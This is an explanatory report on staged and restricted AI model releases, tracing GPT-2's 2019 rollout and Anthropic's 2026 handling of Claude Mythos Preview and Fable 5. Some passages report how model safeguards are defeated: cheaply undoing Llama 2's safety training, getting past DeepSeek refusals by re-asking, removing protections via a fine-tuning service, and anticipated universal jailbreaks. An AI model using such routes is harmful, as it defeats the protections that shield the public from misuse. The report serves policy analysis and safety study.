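# Staged and Restricted Release of AI Models as a Safety Practice

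## How AI models are released, and what a restriction claims

Staged release and restricted release are two ways AI developers hold back a model they consider dangerous. In a staged release, the developer publishes the model in planned steps and studies the effects between steps. In a restricted release, it gives access to selected users and does not promise to expand access. Some people want developers to restrict powerful models first and investigate the risks afterwards, some want them to publish models in full, some would allow full publication once a model has met set conditions, and some suspect that talk of danger is a form of advertising. They also disagree about whether a developer's reasons for withholding one model set a standard for its later safety claims, and about what happens to its credibility if the harm it warned of never occurs.

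The two best-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes fluent continuations of a text, in February 2019. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019), then released larger versions in stages until November. In April 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive co-wrote the GPT-2 post, announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic limited access to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair the flaws first (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

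### Weights, and what a developer gives up with them

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. The largest version of GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run the model and train it further to change its behaviour.

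Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on servers they control and let outsiders send requests through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other programs can use the model). Such a model is closed, however many people use it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this distinction and gives Meta's Llama 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as examples of open-weight models.

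*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do when it serves a model from its own machines. It can monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and shut the model down. (Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.) Anthropic had to shut down two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from them. Anthropic thought the order was a misunderstanding but complied, which it could do only by disabling both models for every customer. It announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

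No developer could have done so with published weights. A developer can ask websites to stop offering the file, but *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that it cannot revoke the copies people already have, and that users can keep sharing them. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. The safeguards are weaker too. Many closed models rely partly on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers, and a person who runs a private copy can leave these out. Refusals trained into the model itself remain after download, but they can soon be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave DeepSeek V4-Pro hacking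 tasks, which it occasionally refused. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which also explains much of the appeal of open models. Users can run them without sending data to anyone, adapt them to their own purposes, and build on a version that no company can alter or retire. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it is safe. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own customisation service, though the developer had the chance to notice and stop them.

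### The range from withheld to open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from a model that nobody outside the company has seen to one that anybody can download. Irene Solaiman led OpenAI's study of the GPT-2 release and later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
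| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement and chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More and more over a period of months | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT at its launch |
| Cloud or API | A connection for programs, sometimes with tools to customise the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
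| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | GPT-J, BLOOM |

Control over the model decreases from the top of the table to the bottom, while outsiders' ability to study it increases. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, identifies a break in this decline when the weights become public, because every power to intervene disappears at once.

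Staged release doesn't quite fit the scale, because it describes how a release proceeds over time, while the other levels describe how people get access. A developer can also admit only selected people at several of the levels, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works fairly well on the developer's own servers, where the developer can cancel an account. It is unreliable for downloads, because a single recipient can spread the file. In 2022, Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

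A model's place on the scale does not determine how many people can use it, or how many of them mean harm. Large models need expensive hardware even when the download is free. *Beyond Release* (2025), a follow-up to the gradient, adds that an accessible interface attracts more users, including more malicious ones. A closed model with an easy-to-use website may well reach more malicious users than downloadable weights that few of them could run.

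### Staging by size, by user and by use

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, by size. It had trained four versions and published the smallest first because the larger ones wrote coherent text more reliably. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company used what it learned from each version to decide about the next. This method suits open weights because each version is a separate file, so a developer can publish the smaller ones and withhold the strongest. But a release cannot be undone, and it helps others reproduce the versions still withheld. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that a motivated group could do this, since OpenAI had already described the model and published a small one.

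Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by group of users, starting with about 50 organisations. In June, Anthropic offered it to roughly 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before receiving access. The safety of this arrangement depends on who is chosen. Solaiman names two drawbacks: users can share their passwords or screens with outsiders, and the developer alone decides who deserves the advantage.

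The remaining way is to let everyone use the model but block some of its uses. On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic publicly launched Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic had arranged for a different model to answer questions about cybersecurity and biology. Vetted users received the same model as the public, under the name Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. A scheme that gives approved users capabilities withheld from the public is called a trusted access programme, and Anthropic's had grown to three tiers by October. Staging by use depends on software that can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. In computer security the two often look alike, because defenders and attackers both want to know where the flaws are. Anthropic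 acknowledged in its June statement that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. It also expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of request.

Developers combine these methods. The partners who received Mythos Preview, for instance, also accepted terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. Observers often cannot tell at the start whether a release is staged or restricted. In its first post on GPT-2, OpenAI promised only a further public discussion in six months, and it introduced the phrase "staged release" in an update in May. Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped to release other models of the same class.

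### Four assertions behind a restriction

Companies keep models to themselves for many reasons, including competition and intellectual property. A company that cites safety has more to explain, because it claims, openly or by implication, that the model can do a particular harm; that release would add to existing risk; that someone will put the delay to use; and that some event or test result would justify lifting the restriction. Outsiders can later check each claim against what happened, though some are much easier to check than others.

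Independent testers can check whether the model has the dangerous ability if they get access to it. AISI got access to Mythos Preview and confirmed an advance over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's own researchers could not describe most of the flaws they had found without helping attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published hashes, which are short codes computed from the unpublished documents. A hash does not reveal a document's contents, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was released.

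The added risk is harder to determine. Researchers call it marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and information already make possible. If a model gives only the same biological information as Wikipedia, the marginal risk of that information is about zero, however alarming it looks. Kapoor and colleagues made the concept central to the debate about open models. Zhang cautions that the comparison needs an agreed baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The baseline also changes over time. When OpenAI published the second-smallest version of GPT-2 in May 2019, it argued that many others could already train a similar model. OpenAI acknowledged that by the time it published the largest version, other groups had released even larger models. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within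 6 to 12 months, a forecast that outsiders can check.

AISI calls that interval preparation time, in which defenders can act before a capability becomes widely available. A developer's plan for using it can be vague or precise. OpenAI wanted to give the AI community more time to discuss the implications, and it is hard to say what would count as failure. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model for defensive work and promised a public report within 90 days. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had so far fixed 75. The figures are Anthropic's own and partly rest on its models' judgement of what is serious, but they show that repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

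Anthropic described the kind of safeguards it needed to end the restriction, but not how strong they had to be. In April it said it would have to develop safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. In May it wrote that no company had strong enough safeguards, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic later said that testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so this work was presumably well advanced by 2 June. Anthropic did not specify in any of the three earlier posts what test result would be sufficient, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging the new safeguards.

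No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a long report on its abilities and safety tests, states that the decision did not follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Critics can instead hold Anthropic to its published reasons. It had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without much stronger safeguards. To justify releasing one later, it had to show that it now had those safeguards, explain why the danger was smaller than it had thought, or argue that rivals had made the restriction pointless. The more exactly a developer states its reasons, the fewer ways it has to justify reversing its decision. OpenAI left itself more room in 2019 by calling its release decision an experiment and writing that it was "not sure that it is the right decision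 today".

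## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release of a large language model

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word of a text, using 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Its largest version was more than ten times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and could continue almost any opening in a matching style. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI laboratories share their research, quotes a well-known sample. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 produced a news story with a named biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI's staff usually needed a few tries to get a good text, and about half the attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit. Some texts contained absurdities such as fires burning under water.

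### The announcement of February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of its four versions of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code, saying that people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". In making this forecast, OpenAI listed harmful uses it could imagine, but it reported no actual cases of such misuse and no experiments on how well it would work.

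The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, although many people believe that OpenAI described the model that way. The phrase seems to have spread through the press. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, a 2019 essay in The Gradient, uses it to characterise a wave of media coverage about AI research in general. By July, Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student who had helped to build a similar model, was describing GPT-2 as "deemed" too dangerous to release, without saying by whom. On 8 April 2026, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) linked to a 2019 Slate article under the headline "OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release".

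The phrase describes what OpenAI did fairly accurately, since the company held the model back for fear of harm, but it leaves out the uncertainty OpenAI expressed. OpenAI had claimed that a delay was worth trying while nobody knew how large the danger was, and later evidence that the danger was small would not refute that claim.

### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million weights, and later corrected them to the figures below.

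| Month (2019) | Version | Published with it | Grounds OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights (124M) | Technical paper, code for generating text | Lets researchers experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355M | Large sets of sample texts from all four versions, a simple detector | Risk well below that of the largest version; many others could train a similar model |
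| August | 774M | A legal agreement for sharing models, a report on the release | Research with partners into misuse and benefits |
| November | 1.5 billion weights (1.5B) | A stronger detector, an updated report | Small gain in credibility, no strong evidence of misuse, help for detection research |

The sample texts let outsiders study the two largest versions to some extent before they could download them. OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each version and setting so that researchers could look for biases and train software to recognise GPT-2's writing.

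In August, OpenAI said that it planned to release the last version within a few months, but that malicious use of the 774M version or a partner's findings could change the plan. It did not say how much misuse or what findings would do so, and it stated no test that the largest model had to pass.

### What OpenAI did between the stages

In the company's report on the release, Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with little skill or money, who may act out of ideology or curiosity. The middle tier consists of people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest tier consists of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as government-sponsored groups.

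OpenAI monitored the kinds of online forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no one who had done it. They generally knew little about machine learning, and they were discussing misuse less by the May release. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which would mean the warning had drawn some would-be abusers to the model. Forum monitoring works for the two lower tiers, whose members often discuss their plans in the open. The report acknowledges that it reveals very little about state-backed groups, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

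OpenAI also gave four research institutions access to versions of GPT-2 that the public could not yet download. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin investigated whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of text.

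Partners signed an agreement that limited them to approved, non-commercial research and barred them from sharing the model. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and send it any paper 30 days before submission. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The agreement gave outside researchers the strongest version months before its public release, under terms that other laboratories could copy. But OpenAI chose who studied the model and could stop them from publishing. Nothing suggests that it suppressed an unwelcome result, but outsiders had to take the arrangement partly on trust.

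### What the partners found

In an early study at Cornell, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person picked the better samples as the model wrote, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% is little evidence of what GPT-2 could do without a human editor. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, although it released the 774M version in the same post.

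The Cornell researchers later compared the three larger versions, using the same news prompt for all three and about 200 respondents for each. Respondents gave the 355M version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M version 6.72 and the 1.5B version 6.91.

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and the resulting models could write propaganda for each ideology. Detection software performed poorly on this material, though the centre thought the software could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that this misuse was technically possible, but not that any extremist group had tried it or would gain from it. Anyone could have attempted the same with the versions of GPT-2 that were already public.

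OpenAI trained a separate model to distinguish the 1.5B version's writing from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. This detector recognised the 1.5B version's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI did not think that was accurate enough for use on its own. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, because even a small error rate produces many false positives on a large website. For example, if 1% of a million posts were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time about both human and machine posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human-written. An adversary could make detection harder by fine-tuning the model or changing how it selects words.

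### How the last release was justified

In November, OpenAI wrote that the survey made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model", because readers found that model's text only slightly more credible than the 774M version's. The difference was 0.19 points on the Cornell scale, compared with 0.65 between the 355M and 774M versions. The 774M version was already public, so OpenAI based its argument on marginal risk, the additional risk from releasing the larger model.

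The inference is reasonable, but the survey supports it only weakly. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, so the researchers could not tell whether it was real. A study with 200 readers per version and one prompt could also miss a difference that mattered on other subjects. Credibility was only part of the concern. The larger versions were also more reliable, so a spammer would need less labour to get usable text from them. OpenAI wrote in November that misuse would become more likely as generators became more reliable.

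Measuring each version against the previous one also has a weakness, because the developer creates the baseline by publishing the previous stage. A series of small steps can add up to a large increase that nobody would have approved at once. By the time OpenAI reported the three scores, it had already taken the largest step they measured. The method works best when the developer also compares each new version with what was available before the first release.

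OpenAI had other reasons for going ahead with the last stage. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but no malicious code or instructions and no actual cases. Withholding the model was also less useful because other groups had released larger ones. OpenAI said its main reason was to provide a complete example of a staged release. It published the weights to help people detect GPT-2's output, and it also released the detector, knowing that adversaries could use it to practise evasion.

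### The replications

In February, OpenAI had admitted that some researchers could reproduce its results, but it hoped its strategy would initially limit how many organisations did so. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Many developers cooperated. Hugging Face held back a large conversational model, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator comparable in size to the public GPT-2. The chip company NVIDIA trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest. Shevlane observes that the scheme depended on such restraint, which was hard to secure because laboratories do not coordinate, each advance is small and many could afford to train a model of this size.

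In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld. He said he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on the project. Google had lent him the expensive hardware for free through a research programme, without a formal application.

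Three OpenAI researchers talked with Leahy for an hour and did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. On 13 June, Leahy announced that he would keep the model private. He argued in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that colleagues should not punish a researcher for delaying a release, even if the worry turns out to be wrong, because otherwise competition will weaken every precaution. This rule would also protect a developer who raised alarms carelessly.

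Leahy's copy performed much worse than GPT-2. *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. His model scored 43.79 on the WikiText-2 test, against 18.67 for GPT-2, and 109.47 against 8.63 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, so keeping it private was largely symbolic. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and followed its paper as closely as he could, but small differences in training were enough to spoil the result. This suggests that withholding those details gave some protection, though Leahy thought the faults would be easy to fix.

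In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did better. They had no experience with language models when they began, and they adapted code from another project, Grover. OpenAI had not published its data, so they rebuilt the collection by gathering pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. *OpenGPT-2* reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most tests and valued the computing, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. The students published the weights, so anyone could download a model of roughly GPT-2's full strength more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

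The students said they published because many others could do what they had done, and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They had also tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's developers about technical details, whereas OpenAI had contacted Leahy almost immediately. By withholding its data, OpenAI had given the students and others a reason to build a public substitute. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

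### Grover and the argument that defenders need the model

The team behind Grover, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, was worried about the same harm as OpenAI but concluded that releasing strong generators publicly helps defend against it. Grover generates news articles and can be given a headline, date or author to write for. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tested how well detectors could identify such articles. Given a moderate amount of training data, the best other detectors distinguished them from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while Grover itself, turned into a detector, reached 92%.

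Zellers argued for release in *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019). He thought the danger was limited for the time being, because Grover's articles were easy to detect and a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep them on message. Withholding the model would not stop a serious adversary, since training the largest version cost only $35,000 and a government could afford something bigger. But researchers could not build good defences without the weights. Letting them query the model through a restricted interface would either fail to prevent misuse or hamper their work.

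In practice the Grover team released its model much as OpenAI had, publishing the smaller versions for everyone and giving the largest to more than 30 research teams whose applications it had checked. Zellers disliked this solution, which took a lot of time and relied on rules his team had made up alone. He and OpenAI disagreed mostly about who should bear the burden of proof. OpenAI held back its strongest version until it felt comfortable with the risk, while Zellers assumed that delay did harm by leaving defenders unprepared.

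OpenAI's experiments later gave him some support. Detectors became more accurate and robust when OpenAI trained them on text from larger models, and the company named detection as a purpose of its final release. Access to the generator improved detection, but Grover's 92% accuracy was still far below what OpenAI thought a working system needed.

### Objections in 2019, and OpenAI's replies

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, had helped develop some of the methods that GPT-2 drew on. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Many of his colleagues thought the model was nothing special and did not deserve the press coverage. Some accused OpenAI of withholding it to attract attention.

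Howard agreed that the model contained no great technical advance, but thought his colleagues had missed why it mattered. Laypeople he had spoken to were stunned by it, and in his view showing that something is possible is often the most important step in developing a technology. The complaint about alarm still had some force, because OpenAI let journalists try the strongest version while researchers working on defences got only a weaker one. Reporters could describe the model's best work, but few specialists could check how typical it was. OpenAI wanted the public to pay attention. It had written in February that people would need to become more sceptical of text they found online.

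Researchers also objected that they could not reproduce or examine the model without access to it. OpenAI answered with the smaller versions, the sample texts and the partnerships. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI put limiting the model's spread ahead of research access when the two conflicted. It relied more on its own monitoring than on the wider research community, where many thought they were well placed to study the risks. The dispute was also about the role of scientists. Many AI researchers thought the social effects of their work came after publication and were outside their control, but OpenAI was now trying to influence those effects through the timing of its releases.

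The third objection was that replication was too easy for the delay to work. Howard estimated that another organisation could train a copy for between $50,000 and $100,000, and that this would take at least a couple of months. He thought those months were useful, and compared the delay to the practice in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details. But he worried about who would be excluded. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations that might help defend against it could not. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. The Brown students' replication was consistent with his estimates. They put their costs at $50,000, and their copy appeared six months after the announcement.

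OpenAI largely accepted the facts behind this objection. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that "security through obscurity" (protection by keeping things hidden) was not a workable release strategy for the future. OpenAI said it had only ever meant to gain time. That is consistent with the February announcement, but if so, the value of the staged release depends on what people did with the time.

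OpenAI also had defenders outside the company. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), a reply to the essay that had urged OpenAI to publish the model, challenged the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. It argued that the goals people use AI for matter more as the technology becomes more powerful.

### Limits of the experiment

Between February and November, OpenAI looked for misuse of models that were weaker than the one it was worried about. If nobody misused the 355M version, the model may have been too weak, potential abusers may have lacked the skill, or the danger may never have been large. Monitoring forums could not show which explanation was correct. It also could not detect a competent state-backed operation, and with detectors at 95% accuracy, machine-written propaganda could have circulated unrecognised. OpenAI acknowledged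 that it could not be aware of every threat.

It is also impossible to say how much harm the delay prevented, if any, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the 1.5B version in February. The benefits are almost as hard to establish. The nine months produced detectors, studies and a public argument about publication, but some of this would have happened anyway, and some might have gone faster with the full model available. Solaiman noted in 2023 that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so the intervals between the stages were short for such research.

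Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on it in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. He saw such timing errors as a serious problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policies. People have since misused more capable text models, but this does not show that the 2019 delay was well timed.

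OpenAI hoped that developers of more powerful models would treat GPT-2 as a test case. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that developers create frameworks for weighing the benefits of publication against its risks, help outside researchers analyze those risks, and set up channels for laboratories to discuss unreleased models. OpenAI had found such conversations awkward because they involved trade secrets and it was often unclear whom to contact. It continued this work with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. In 2020, instead of publishing the weights of its next large language model, GPT-3, in stages, OpenAI offered the model only through an API. Shevlane regards this as a more radical departure from scientific publishing than anything OpenAI had done with GPT-2.

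## The case for restricting access first

The main argument for restricting access first is that a developer can widen a restricted release later but cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Supporters add that nobody can learn how people will misuse a model until someone outside the company has it, so a small initial release is a low-risk way to find out. They also expect defenders who get a dangerous capability early to use the time to protect everyone else.

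### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists use the term option value for the benefit of keeping a choice open while new information may still arrive. Suppose a developer thinks publishing a model has a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Publishing gains 4 units on average (9 minus 5), so a developer that had to decide today should publish. But if a trial with a few users would reveal which case is true, the developer could publish only in the good case and gain 9 units on average, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting is then better if the delay loses less than 5 units. If the trial would detect the danger only half the time, that limit falls to 2.5 units.

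The case for restricting access first is strongest when delay does little harm and the trial is informative. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company learns most by putting systems into the world carefully and improving its safeguards as it goes. But a trial with vetted users reveals more about a model's abilities than about misuse, because the developer has chosen people who are unlikely to misuse it. OpenAI had the opposite problem with GPT-2, because the public had only the weaker versions.

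*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies in a mathematical model and gives open weights a one-time penalty for being irreversible. But Commey notes that restricted access can also cause lasting losses, for instance if intruders compromise the provider or it falls under political control.

### Structured access

To be able to change access later, a developer has to let people use a model without letting them copy it. Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. He observes that a model is both information that people can inspect and copy and a tool that they can use. Structured access gives users the tool without the information they would need to rebuild it.

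The developer needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what, either through the model's training or through procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from removing those limits or building a copy without them. Both sets work best when the model stays on the developer's servers.

Shevlane argues that a developer cannot get the same result as restricting access by publishing some parts of a model and hiding others. In 2019, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could not generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure and also applies the term to GPT-2, whose smaller versions were worse at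 everything, including harmless writing.

Shevlane gives GPT-3 as an early example of structured access. OpenAI sorted the model's uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. Shevlane also wanted outside researchers to be able to study closed models. For example, a researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. This would partly address researchers' complaint in 2019 that they could not examine GPT-2, although they would still depend on the developer's cooperation.

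### When publication helps attackers more

Withholding research makes people less safe if publishing it would help defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that how much attackers gain depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to use the research but could not have done it themselves, a range the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone". Published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

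The same two questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread. Programmers can often write a software patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse would often be more like the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no update can change.

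Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not measure this, and they left out the other benefits of open science, which they thought might outweigh the harm. They also rejected the argument that a paper does no damage if another group will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable way to choose a norm, but a developer cannot use it to predict what its own restraint will achieve when others ignore the norm, as the Brown students did with GPT-2.

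### The comparison with software flaws

When security researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its maker privately and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a repair before publishing the details. This practice is called coordinated or responsible disclosure. OpenAI borrowed the term in 2019, calling the staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) lists three conditions under which the practice works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before others rediscover it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack.

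The comparison fits Mythos Preview quite well. Much of the danger came from specific flaws in existing software, which the partners could find and repair before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also applied ordinary disclosure to the flaws. The company planned to publish full details 135 days after each private report, according to *Claude Mythos #2* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi.

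The analogy with withholding details of a software flaw until it is patched fails because a patch does not remove the general ability to find flaws. Once attackers have a comparable model, they can use it against programs the early-access partners never checked and code written since. The maker of a faulty program also knows when it has finished the repair, whereas a developer withholding a model must decide for itself when defenders have had enough time.

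Conditions for disclosing even individual flaws are getting worse. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites data showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Many organisations cannot patch nearly that fast. In a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment, only 15% installed patches at least once a month.

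The comparison fits GPT-2 much less well. OpenAI feared fake news and impersonation, and nine months was too short to change how people decide which texts to trust. When defenders have no good fix, a temporary restriction only postpones the harm, and the argument for restriction becomes an argument for keeping the model closed indefinitely.

### Giving defenders the capability first

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), an earlier report from IAPS, warns that withholding a model from everyone, including defenders, can leave organisations exposed to attackers who steal a similar model, build one or use an open one. It recommends "differential access", arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders, chosen by how securely each can handle the model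 and how much other people depend on them. In the report's most restrictive example, the model's operator, perhaps a government, lets hardly anyone use the model but runs simulated attacks for other organisations as a service.

Landolt and colleagues used game theory to test whether a head start helps defenders. In their model, a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. With the study's estimates for Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit, and a defender with the same model needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker who has only Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, needs nearly 12 weeks.

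Giving both sides a better model did not help the defender much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, it was 0.26. In a version of the game with two flaws, the best head start was 24 weeks, but that figure depends on an assumed cost of delay. The success rates are also estimates, made by having GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert. The game also assumes that attackers cannot get a comparable model elsewhere during the head start.

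Commey drops that last assumption. In this model, a head start works only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

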